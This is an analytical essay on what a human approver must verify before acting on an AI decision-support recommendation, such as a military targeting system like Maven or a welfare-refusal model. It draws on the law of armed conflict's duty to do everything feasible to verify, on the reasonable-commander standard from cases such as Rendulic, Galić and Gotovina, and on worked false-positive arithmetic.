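# What a human overseer must verify before approving an AI recommendation

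## Approving an AI recommendation, and why the law of war is a starting point

A decision-support system is software that recommends a classification or an action and leaves the decision to a person. Armies use such systems to nominate targets, insurers and benefits offices to flag claims for refusal, police forces to identify faces, and some lawyers to draft court filings. In each case a person, the approver, must agree before the recommendation is acted on. If the approver accepts a wrong recommendation, a bomb can hit the wrong house or a sick person can lose their income. What the approver must check before agreeing depends partly on the law and partly on which errors people are able to catch. The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, has dealt with a version of this problem for decades.

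### One approval, step by step

The Maven Smart System is a targeting platform that the software company Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user gets from raw data to a strike. The explainer draws partly on demonstrations by the Pentagon and unpublished documents from Palantir, so it shows the system as they present it, which may differ from how a tired crew uses it.

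The system first takes in data, and in 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. During the 2026 war in Iran, these included radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The approver sees one map, but it is much harder to see how old a given record is or who entered it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that integrated interfaces of this kind hide the underlying layers of computation and make it difficult to question where data came from.

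Computer-vision models then classify objects in live video and put a yellow box around each possible target. A box around a school bus can look just like a box around a troop carrier. The boxes also draw the approver's attention away from anything the model did not box.

Next, the user selects a boxed target, and the software recommends and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. These comparisons bear on how to carry out the strike, but not on whether the object in the box is labeled correctly.

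The user can then order the strike from the same screen, though in practice several people may have to approve it. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the system in exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where a request passed from intelligence analysts to the decision-makers who chose targets, and then to the firing units. The chain is longer for planned air campaigns. Defense One (2026) describes staff turning a target database into a war plan and the war plan into orders for aircrews, under a Pentagon policy that humans must select all targets. People late in such a chain see that others have already approved, and can easily assume that those people also checked.

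Finally someone fires, and the user watches the effects through the same kinds of sensor that fed the system at the start.

A welfare decision can follow the same steps. A model scores the claim from the records it is given, the screen shows "refuse", a caseworker clicks to approve, and the payment stops. The caseworker sees the score and perhaps a summary. If the database has merged two people with the same name, the screen may not show the error.

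### Approving is less than deciding, and reading is less than verifying

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains why the approver matters. When an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so the approver is a safeguard, at least on paper. Blanchard and Bruun also describe how time pressure and too much trust in the machine can turn the operator into a passive approver, which removes the safeguard and makes the system effectively an autonomous weapon.

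Someone who makes a decision works from the evidence to a conclusion and knows which alternatives they rejected, whereas someone approving a recommendation is given the conclusion and has to work back to the evidence, if there is time. Zhang (2025), in a University of Munich doctoral thesis on AI support for human decisions, attributes much of the trouble people have with AI advice to this arrangement. Because they took no part in producing the recommendation, they often cannot work with it effectively, especially when it is wrong.

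Sources disagree about how much people still decide in military practice. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examined the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023 and concluded that tools presented as aids increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the Israeli military's position is that AI serves only the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that people later corroborate the intelligence and lawyers review the attack. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a system that supplies the candidates at an early stage has already settled most of what the later stages will consider. The value of the later human checks then depends on whether the corroboration could have revealed a mistake.

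Verification here means a step that could reveal that a recommendation is wrong before anyone acts on it. Rereading the file doesn't qualify if it would read the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong. *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (Lubin, 2022) opens with a case that didn't depend on AI. In November 2019, Israeli forces struck a compound in Deir al-Balah, in Gaza, which their records listed as an "infrastructure target" of the armed group Islamic Jihad. The strike killed a family of eight. A family of herders had been living in the shacks there for quite some time. According to press reports cited in the paper, nobody had reviewed the designation since making it or checked the area for civilians at any stage. An officer could have reread the target file without finding the error, but a recent check of who was coming and going might have stopped the strike.

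Civil regulators make a similar distinction. EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Union's data-protection supervisor, defines human oversight as a person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. A person can monitor a screen all day, with a working "reject" button, and never evaluate a decision.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a person or thing that the system wrongly flags, such as a bakery labelled as a weapons store. Two rates describe how often this happens, and people frequently confuse them.

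Suppose a system examines 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military (the numbers are invented). It flags 95 of the military buildings and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Its *false positive rate*, the share of all non-targets that it wrongly flags, is 99 in 9,900, or 1%. But the approver sees only the 194 flagged buildings, and 99 of them are civilian, so the *share of wrong flags* is 51%.

In general, if $p$ is the proportion of real targets among everything examined, $s$ the proportion of real targets that the system flags, and $f$ the false positive rate, then

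$$\text{share of wrong flags} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+sp}$$

The share of flags that are wrong rises as real cases become rarer. If one building in 1,000 is military instead of one in 100, about 91% of the same system's flags are wrong. An approver who knows only that the system "has a 1% error rate" therefore can't tell how likely the recommendation on the screen is to be wrong.

The *detection rate* belongs to the human: it is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer in the first example rejects 33 of the 99 civilian buildings, the detection rate is one third. Even if the same reviewer never rejects a real target, 66 of the 161 buildings approved are still civilian, which is 41%. (The detection rate alone can flatter, too. Someone who rejects everything scores 100%.)

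*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. It lowers the detection rate. An analyst shows this bias when they notice children's clothes on a washing line but still approve the "barracks" label because the system is usually right.

Lack of time can also weaken an overseer's review. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff, and that army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 did nothing but approve and reject, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, giving an assurance that humans will always make the final decisions, while AI cuts processes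 that took hours or days to seconds.

Software that gathers data faster could give people more time to check its recommendations, but they could also use that time to process more targets, and the reported figures suggest the latter. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but it gives figures only for speed, not for errors. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

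### Why begin with the law of war

Commanders have long had to act, often in a hurry, on intelligence that other people gathered, knowing that a mistake could kill someone. An approver facing an AI recommendation is in a similar position. The law of armed conflict already has rules for this situation, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The standard for judging the result is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that this law lets people rely on automated tools to some extent, and that humans remain responsible for the legal judgement however good the tool is. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that an army cannot use a shortage of time as an excuse if it created the shortage itself.

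The law of war fits the approval of AI recommendations closely enough that people now use its rules to debate a strike involving AI, the February 2026 bombing of a school in Minab, Iran. *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted the bombing among "indiscriminate attacks" by the United States.

The law has a large gap, however, at the stage where AI enters. Lubin points out that the rules cover the attack but barely cover how intelligence agencies should produce, analyse and verify the information behind it. A commander must verify, but the treaties create few if any concrete duties for the people or software supplying that information.

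### Whom the rules bind

Additional Protocol I supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and contains most of the treaty rules on how to conduct hostilities between states. It binds the states that have joined it. A Chatham House paper records that the United States signed on 12 December 1977, the day the treaty opened for signature, but the country never became a party. Turkey is the only other NATO member that is not a party, according to Articles of War's *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024). States outside the treaty are still bound by customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states generally do in the belief that law requires it. Schoettler explains that custom supplies the rules when a party to a conflict has not ratified a treaty, and can fill gaps even when every party has. Just Security's *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual* says it has long been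 clear that the United States accepts much of the Protocol as custom that binds parties and non-parties alike. Exactly how much it accepts is less clear, and a 2011 yearbook chapter, *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, found no single authoritative list.

Armies can interpret the same agreed rule differently. The United States accepts the Protocol's definition of a military objective, roughly an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. But it interprets the definition to include "war-sustaining" objects, such as the oil business that financed the Islamic State. Most states think the link between such objects and military action is too remote. So if a system recommends striking an oil depot of that kind, an American approver may consider the recommendation correct while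 an allied officer considers it a false positive, even if they agree on all the facts.

### Where the comparison with civil decisions is weak

The law of war permits killing that no civil authority could defend. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy* stresses that an attack can be lawful even when the attacker is certain that civilians will die, provided the attack is otherwise lawful. The expected deaths must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A benefits office has no comparable authority to cut off a claimant it knows to be eligible on the grounds that the wider savings justify it.

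Those deaths are foreseen, but in practice the law is also lenient about killings by mistake. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, find that militaries generally hold nobody responsible when a strike hits the wrong people, although several international courts have treated recklessness as enough for criminal intent. An approver in a hospital or a welfare office should not rely on that leniency. They often have days to decide when a commander has only minutes, so a duty to do what is feasible should require more of them.

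Military decisions are also largely secret. Khan had to sue the Pentagon to obtain the more than 1,300 records of civilian-casualty reports on which the article draws. Victims seldom have a remedy, and Lubin writes that the present law leaves them no recourse to seek compensation. When an office wrongly refuses someone's claim, that person can often appeal, and the office learns from the appeal that its reviewer missed something. Armies get far less of this correction. The law of war is therefore a good source for what an approver owes, but it provides poor evidence of how often approvers get it right.

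The same practical questions remain for soldiers and caseworkers. What must the approver check, and what may they take from the system on trust? How thorough must the check be when time is short? How certain must they be before approving? Who should check if the approver lacks the skill or access? How can anyone prove afterwards that the check happened?

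## The duty to do everything feasible to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions that an attacker owes to civilians. The central one for an approver is paragraph 2(a)(i), which binds "those who plan or decide" on an attack. Before attacking, they must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object, that it has no special protection, as a hospital does, that it is a military objective, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking it. A label on a screen usually bears on only one of these points. For example, a correct label of "military truck" does not show whether the truck is being used as an ambulance.

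The rule probably also binds states that have not joined the treaty. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers it likely to be customary law in both wars between states and civil wars.

### Who must verify, and what verifying involves

The words "plan or decide" cover more people than the one who gives final approval. An officer who builds a target list is planning attacks, and an approver who accepts an entry from the list is deciding on one. Most of these people never see the target. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) accepts that they have to work from what intelligence services give them. He holds the intelligence service responsible for unreliable information, and the decision-makers responsible if they had reliable information but still decided wrongly through incompetence,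 negligence or bad faith. Software can't be held responsible, so when an army puts a program between the two, the people on either side have to answer for its errors. The treaties give little help in determining which of those people is responsible because, as Lubin complained, they barely regulate intelligence work.

The duty concerns effort, so an attacker can verify properly and still be wrong. Quéguiner doesn't think it obliges a poor army to buy sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. It does oblige every army to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it, so an army with many drones and analysts must check more than an army with few. If there is doubt, the attacker must get more information before attacking, and a bombing raid on mere suspicion is itself a violation. Quéguiner takes the requirement to get more information from the Red Cross's guide to the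 treaty, the *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, 1987). Most of the guide's contributors had sat in the Red Cross delegation at the conference that drafted the treaty.

The commander therefore has to assess how reliable the information is, including how old it is. Quéguiner writes that if time has passed between the plan and the attack, the attacker must update the information in case the target has changed. Such an update might have corrected the old entry for the compound at Deir al-Balah. The enemy may also be deceiving the attacker, as Yugoslav forces did in 1999 when they set out decoys for NATO to bomb. A decoy that fools a pilot may well fool an image classifier, and looking again through the same camera won't expose it.

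In 2000, the committee that reviewed that NATO campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". In its view, a commander must set up an effective intelligence system to collect and evaluate information about possible targets, and must direct the forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets properly. Commanders and aircrews keep some discretion over which resources to use and how. A headquarters that installs a system like Maven has done a lot to collect information, but it is more likely to fall short on evaluating it, since merging 179 sources into one map doesn't show whether any of them is right.

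The committee also wrote that if precautions have worked in "a very high percentage of cases", a small number of failures doesn't necessarily make them inadequate. This reasoning could be used to defend an automated system with a good average. Quéguiner accepts it only in part, arguing that each incident still needs its own review and that repeated failures oblige the attacker to adjust the precautions. The number of people affected also depends on the number of strikes. If precautions work in 99% of strikes, ten out of 1,000 go wrong, and 1,000 out of 100,000. The failures may also have one cause, such as an outdated database that repeatedly produces the same error.

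The ICTY committee's report has limits as an authority. The committee was advising on criminal charges, which required intention or recklessness, not just simple negligence. It relied exclusively on documents, most of them public, and never travelled to Yugoslavia. It advised against any investigation, partly because it thought one was unlikely to produce enough evidence. Amnesty International objected that the committee hadn't explained what the difficulty with the evidence would be. The report's sentence on intelligence systems has held up better, and Wolf relies on it.

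### Constant care, and calling off an attack

The first paragraph of Article 57 requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. Quéguiner argues that this paragraph is more than a preamble, although people often read it as one because its wording is so general. Quéguiner's reason is that it has a wider scope than the clauses below it. The duty to verify applies to attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy, whereas "military operations" also include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting starts.

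That difference matters for AI because much of the work that determines whether a recommendation is right happens before anyone plans a particular attack. Staff load the map data, choose which records to trust and set the score above which the system flags someone. The duty of constant care plausibly covers this work once a campaign is under way. The duty is harder to apply to a purchase in peacetime, since the Red Cross commentary, as Quéguiner quotes it, limits military operations to what armed forces do "with a view to combat".

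Paragraph 2(b) requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the objective isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The commentary applies this duty to planners but primarily to the people carrying out the attack, who can't use their orders as an excuse. Quéguiner gives an example from 14 April 1999. NATO had already attacked a convoy several times when its planners began to have doubts, because Yugoslav forces didn't usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to look. After reports that civilian vehicles were mixed in with military ones, NATO called off the attacks. The second aircraft was a real check because its crew could have either confirmed or contradicted the planners' doubts. Quéguiner adds that the planners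 might still be liable for not having had those doubts before the first wave.

The duty can continue even after launch. Another pilot in the same campaign released a guided weapon at a radar, then noticed a church beside the radar and steered the weapon into the woods.

This may be the most demanding part of Article 57 for people late in a chain of approvals, because they can't assume that earlier approvers checked. Suppose an aircrew has orders to bomb a command centre and sees a red cross on the roof. According to Quéguiner, the crew must suspend the attack, report what they saw and ask for confirmation, and the attack stays suspended unless further information confirms that the target is military. A reply that repeats the original label wouldn't count as further information. The weak point is the phrase "becomes apparent". A screen with a yellow box and a ranked list of weapons makes very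 little apparent, so its designer partly determines how often anyone will see a reason to stop.

### Two readings of "feasible"

When Britain signed the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" meant what was practically possible in all the circumstances of the attack, including those "relevant to the success of military operations". Quéguiner recounts that this last phrase caused trouble because it seemed to let armies put military interests first. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it added humanitarian interests to its declaration. Belgium, Spain and Italy adopted the same wording, which was later included in a treaty on mines and booby-traps. Under that treaty's definition, which Human Rights Watch uses, a precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the moment, including both humanitarian and military considerations. Algeria's 1989 declaration,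 recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database, refers only to the circumstances and "the information and means available at the time", without mentioning military success.

One can read this formula as requiring any check the attacker could have carried out with the people, equipment and time at hand. On this reading, if a drone was available and the target was a fixed building, the attacker had to send the drone. Cost matters only if it makes the check unworkable.

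Wolf reads the formula as a balance. On one side are the civilians a precaution would save from death or injury. On the other is its military cost, which may be delay, extra staff, more danger to the army's own troops, or real targets that escape. A precaution is feasible, and so obligatory, when the lives saved outweigh the cost of taking it. (The article's own sentence has "the military costs of not taking it", but the rest of the passage shows that this is a slip.)

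In Wolf's example, suppose an army flags 1,000 people. It could halve the share of wrong flags by using a more complex set of indicators, but this would cause some delay and require more computing.

- If 20% of the flags are wrong, 200 of the 1,000 people are civilians, and the better indicators spare 100 of them.
- If 1% are wrong, ten are civilians, and the better indicators spare five.

The army may well have to accept the delay with the 20% system, but may not have to with the 1% system, depending on how harmful the delay would be. Wolf calls these figures false positive rates, although in this example they are the shares of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. The arithmetic also leaves out any wrong flags the human reviewer would catch. If reviewers caught a third of the wrong flags either way, the better indicators would spare 67 people with the 20% system and about three with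 the 1% system.

On the practicability reading, the army must use the better indicators in both situations because five lives are reason enough to require them. This holds as long as the army has the computers and the delay doesn't defeat the attack. But almost any check is possible if an army is willing to wait, so supporters of this reading eventually have to say how long a delay makes a check impracticable. They are then also weighing a check's drawbacks against its benefits.

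Balancing the burden of a check against the lives it would save lets a party avoid the duty. The army that would like to skip the check also estimates both the burden and the number of people saved. It usually does so in secret, and nothing stops it from giving great weight to an hour's delay.

Wolf allows an army to reject a precaution as too burdensome only if the attack would still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality without it. Saving time therefore can't justify an indiscriminate attack. Wolf also lists measuring the system's error rate as the first possible precaution, because the benefit of any other precaution can't be quantified without it. It seems to follow that an army that has never measured what share of its system's flags are wrong can't credibly claim that a check would have saved too few people to justify it.

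This answers only part of the objection. The rules on distinction and proportionality would apply even without the duty to verify, so they can't show how much that duty adds. Wolf says in a footnote that weighing delay against lives need not follow the proportionality test, under which civilian losses must not be excessive, but doesn't supply another way to decide how many lives would justify an hour's delay.

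Wolf's argument that the burden of a check counts is the stronger one, because states agreed to a formula that includes "military considerations". But a check doesn't become optional whenever a staff officer thinks it isn't worth the burden. If an army skipped an available check, it should have to show how great the burden would have been, since nobody else has the figures.

### Where in the process the duty applies

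Wolf divides the use of a targeting system into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at every one, including several that the approver never sees. Wolf's example is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among Gaza's residents. The description of Lavender comes from a 2024 article in +972 Magazine. Its accuracy is disputed, and Wolf doesn't vouch for it.

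The process begins with legal qualification, when someone decides which kinds of people or objects the army may lawfully attack. Here that meant members of the two armed groups, and nothing in the reporting suggests that software made the decision. The army then chooses whether soldiers will classify potential targets by themselves, which is slower, or with a system's help. Wolf sees no inherent reason why the system should make more mistakes than the soldiers, so either method could be the better choice.

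Next, the army chooses the features it will use to identify targets. Phone records don't directly show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so Lavender reportedly relied on proxies, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones and addresses. People can lawfully be attacked because of their status or conduct, but changing address is never itself a lawful ground for attack. The proxies are useful only to the extent that they correlate with membership, and many civilians in a war zone change address.

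At the classification stage, the system applies the features. Lavender reportedly rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold, whom a person then confirmed or rejected. Finally, the army has to identify and locate the people on the list. A second program, reportedly named "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a target arrived home.

An ordinary patrol needs only one of the last two stages. A soldier who meets someone on the road asks either whether the person belongs to the enemy group or whether this is the particular person the army is looking for. Wolf points out that a list like Lavender's requires both answers, because the system classifies people who are nowhere in sight and someone has to find them later. The errors then compound. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten people on the list are real members, that tracking finds the right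 person nine times in ten, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated. Only 81% of the strikes would then hit the listed person and be right that the person is a member. American forces ran into the tracking problem in Iraq in 2003, when they hunted Iraqi leaders by intercepting satellite phones. Quéguiner observes that a traced phone doesn't necessarily lead to its owner.

Wolf argues from the purpose of Article 57 that it covers all these stages, although the standard examples in the legal literature concern qualification, such as whether a given bridge is a military objective. Analysts could study a factory carefully and rightly conclude that it is military, but the air force could then bomb from a very high altitude to protect its pilots, leaving them unable to tell the factory from similar civilian ones. If the duty ended with qualification, careless identification could lawfully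 undo the analysts' work. NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was an error of identification, because the attackers had taken the embassy for a different building. The ICTY committee's words about identifying targets properly also support Wolf's argument.

The argument is harder to make for the choice of features. A contractor may make that choice months before anyone plans an attack, and the clause applies to "those who plan or decide". One reply is that the treaty binds states, and a state that plans its attacks with the contractor's features has adopted them. The duty of constant care may cover some of the choices that the clause misses, at least those the army makes or revisits during a war.

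If Wolf is right, an approver can do everything properly and still take the final step in a violation, because the state failed at a stage the approver couldn't see. In that case, an army also can't meet its whole duty by telling approvers to be careful.

### Does speed reduce the duty?

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, according to a White House count reported by the Arms Control Association. That is about 340 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. American officials described the pace as an advantage in itself because it kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. Someone could then argue that an army fighting at high speed owes less verification, because speed brings military advantage and what is feasible depends on the time available.

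Speed helps much more against some targets than others. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a factory will normally still be there hours later, and the White House count also includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. For targets that appear suddenly, Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis based on criteria set in advance, provided it still leaves room for practical precautions. In Iraq in 2003, assessments of likely civilian harm reportedly worked rather well for planned targets but often failed for sudden ones, because there was no time to make them precise enough.

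Feasibility also depends on time, since the agreed definition refers to the circumstances ruling at the moment of the attack. But the time available for each target depends on the number of reviewers as well as the number of strikes. At 340 targets a day, 20 people working eight hours each and splitting the targets between them would have 28 minutes per target. A hundred people would have well over two hours. The White House figure therefore measures the pace of US strikes but not how hurried the checks were. A high tempo makes checking infeasible only if the army also keeps its team of reviewers small, and the army normally decides the size of that team.

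Human Rights Watch accepts that what is feasible depends on operational constraints, but argues that a party should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" it then offers as an excuse, for instance by choosing an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for verification. One of its examples is ASGARD, a British prototype that took part in a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, so an army that buys such a system is choosing to work within that shorter time.

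This is hard to dispute as a matter of justice, but its legal standing is less settled. Human Rights Watch, which is campaigning for a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions, supports the point by citing the article by Dorsey and Bo rather than a court ruling. "Self-imposed" time pressure is also hard to define. An attacker that picks the day a campaign begins has created some of its own time pressure, and an army may adopt a fast system because its enemy already has one. Because states agreed that military considerations count, speed must be given some weight.

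Wolf's stages suggest that the army should weigh the value of speed when it chooses a method, since that choice is itself a step at which it must do everything feasible to verify. The army has to ask whether a slower method would save enough civilians to justify the lost time. If it honestly concludes that the faster method is justified, it has already counted the benefit of speed. It shouldn't count that benefit again by treating the resulting hurry as unavoidable when an approver has only seconds to look at a screen. Time pressure from the enemy is different, because the army had no such choice to make.

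Scale also weakens the tempo argument. An army pays for better indicators or a corrected database largely once, but the benefit grows with every person it flags. In Wolf's example, where 1% of flags are wrong, halving the errors spares five people in every 1,000 flagged. If the army flags 13,000 people with the same system, it spares 65 for much the same cost. An army that strikes faster therefore gains more from such improvements, even if it has less time to spend on each target.

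## The reasonable commander: what the approver is taken to know

Anyone who judges an approval afterwards knows the outcome, which the approver didn't. In the law of war, the standard meant to correct for this is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Article 57 doesn't contain the phrase "reasonable commander". Courts and military lawyers developed the standard over several decades, and they left room for argument about which information counts as "available". For someone approving an AI recommendation, available information could mean what was on the screen, everything in the army's databases, or whatever they would have found by looking.

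### General Rendulic and the destruction of Finnmark

In late 1944 a German army under General Lothar Rendulic retreated from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges, ports and communication lines. Rendulic expected Soviet troops to follow and wanted to leave them nothing to use, but they didn't come as far as he had expected. An American tribunal at Nuremberg later tried him and other generals in the Hostages case, which mostly concerned killings of civilians in the Balkans.

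In the UN War Crimes Commission's report of the 1948 judgment (reproduced in the Legal Tools Database), the judges conceded that the destruction could well seem unnecessary in hindsight. They still acquitted Rendulic on this charge, because they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Strong Soviet forces were pursuing him, with two or three land routes open to them and ships that could land troops behind his lines. Germany had just recalled his four best mountain divisions, which cut his army by about half. He knew little about Soviet intentions because extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

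*Honest Errors?* (2021), a conference announcement from the Swedish Defence University, calls the resulting "Rendulic Rule" a key principle of modern customary law. The rule's protection is limited. The judges had more than the general's word to rely on, since the gun emplacements and foxholes his troops had dug showed that they expected an attack. The facts also had to be capable of justifying his decision once he had considered "all the factors and existing possibilities". Whether he was honest is still an open question, and a book about the case by Hayashi, Lingaas and colleagues includes a chapter on it. The tribunal convicted Rendulic on other charges and sentenced him to 20 years.

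The same judges were much stricter with generals who claimed ignorance. One defendant, Kuntze, said he had never heard of the rounding up of Jews and Roma in his area, but the tribunal treated him as knowing about it because he had received reports of it as commander. It held that a commander can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't read his reports, or that he didn't ask for more when a report was plainly inadequate.

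Lawyers call what a person really knew *actual knowledge*, and what the law treats them as having known *constructive knowledge*. The limits of Rendulic's actual knowledge helped him because he had little chance of learning more, whereas Kuntze could have learned the truth by reading his mail. The rulings on reports concern crimes committed in occupied territory that the generals governed, so they apply to approving targets only by analogy.

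### Galić and the well-informed attacker

In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal, the ICTY, set out a more demanding version of the standard in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo during a campaign of shelling and sniping against civilians. According to ICRC's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić*, a Red Cross teaching case, the trial chamber asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making "reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. It used a similar test for identifying people, under which nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant.

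Under this wording, honesty is no longer enough. An approver who sincerely trusts a label but has read nothing else isn't well informed, and one who ignores contrary evidence open in another window isn't making reasonable use of it.

The chamber also refused to judge attacks by their results, which can count against an attacker. According to the tribunal's own digest, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic*, it cited a German declaration that decisions must be judged on the information available at the time, "and not on the basis of hindsight". In one shelling, half the victims turned out to be soldiers, but the chamber still found the attack disproportionate because of the civilian harm that anyone planning it would have expected. An approver who skips every check therefore doesn't meet the standard by happening to hit a real target.

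The judgment is less clear about attackers who didn't know the victims were civilians but should have. Prosecutors had to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, but the chamber also held that mere negligence isn't enough for the crime. The digest omits "should have been aware". This matters for criminal liability, which is narrower than the duty to verify, so an approver can fail to make a proper check without committing a crime.

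### Gotovina and the 200-metre line

Neither judgment put a number on reasonableness. The judges who tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina used one to answer a somewhat different question. In 1995 his artillery shelled Knin and other towns in the Krajina, a Serb-held region of Croatia, and the judges had to infer from where the shells landed whether the gunners had aimed at military targets. They accepted that a shell landing within 200 metres of a legitimate target had been aimed at it, and counted anything further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In April 2011 the ICTY sentenced Gotovina to 24 years.

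The appeal judgment, ICTY (2012), summarises what three officers had told the trial judges about accuracy. One put the error of a 130-millimetre gun at 70 to 75 metres in distance. A second described a larger gun firing from 14.5 kilometres, for which wind, temperature and other outside factors could each move the impact by 18 to 60 metres. The third thought a first shot within 400 metres was acceptable. No witness had proposed the 200-metre limit. Prosecutors defended it as generous to Gotovina, who argued that a 400-metre limit would have left only 13 impacts outside it.

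The ICTY appeals chamber held unanimously that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre standard. It noted that the Croatian guns had been 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres farther from their targets than in the second witness's example, and that he had said accuracy falls with distance. The judges disagreed about the consequences. Voudouri, in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, quotes the passage where the majority found reasonable doubt even about the most distant impacts, because the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles and the court had no reliable estimate of their error. Judges Agius and Pocar dissented from the decision, which freed Gotovina.

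A group of military lawyers had already criticized the trial judgment for misapplying the law of targeting. Opinio Juris' *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report (Updated)* (2012) argued in response that the group had misdescribed what the judgment held.

The appeal chamber's objection to the artillery evidence applies equally to many accuracy figures for AI. An error rate measured in one set of conditions is a poor guide to the error rate in another, so a figure from clear daytime images is weak support for a recommendation based on a hazy picture at dusk. Because nobody could supply a reliable margin of error for the artillery, the defendant got the benefit of the doubt and was acquitted. An army that never measures how often its targeting software is wrong may likewise be harder to convict. This follows from the burden of proof in a criminal trial and does not excuse the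 army from its duty to verify.

### One mistake, judged in three ways

Suppose a system recommends striking a warehouse that it has classified as a weapons store. The screen shows the label, a high score and a photograph from last month. Two weeks ago, an officer who works with aid agencies recorded that one of them now stores flour there. The correction sits in a database that the targeting system doesn't read. A captain approves the strike, which kills six people unloading sacks. (The case is invented.)

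Whether the captain is at fault depends on what the law presumes they knew and how hard the correction was to find.

| How hard the correction was to find | The captain must know what was on the screen | The captain must know everything the army held | The captain must know what a reasonable search would have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain could search the other database in two minutes | Not at fault | At fault | At fault |
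| The captain had no access and didn't know the database existed | Not at fault | At fault | Not at fault, though headquarters may be |
| The officer had filed the correction under the wrong street | Not at fault | At fault | Probably not at fault |

The first two standards give the same answer in every row, so they can't distinguish a careful captain from a careless one. Judging by the screen alone would also reward an army for showing its approvers less. Judging by everything the army held would blame the captain for facts they had no way of learning. That standard makes more sense for the army as a whole, which can connect its databases or at least tell people that they exist. The Hostages tribunal came close to applying it to generals, because staff had sent the reports to headquarters for the generals' benefit. That reasoning doesn't apply to the captain, because nobody sent them the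 correction.

The wording in Galić fits a reasonable search best. How long the search should last is a matter of feasibility.

Software that merges many sources makes more information available, so an approver can reasonably be expected to find more. If the targeting system had included the aid officer's records, the captain could perhaps have opened the correction with one click. But the software might also have given the correction little weight and displayed the same high score. The army would then have held the decisive fact while its own software kept it from the captain, whose job was to judge. The Hostages judges refused to let a commander use his own dereliction as a defence. By the same reasoning, an army that chose such a display shouldn't benefit from the captain's ignorance.

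### What to know about the system itself

When the information is an AI output, a well-informed approver has to know something about where it came from. The approver could reasonably ask how old the data is, how often the system is wrong, and in what conditions it fails.

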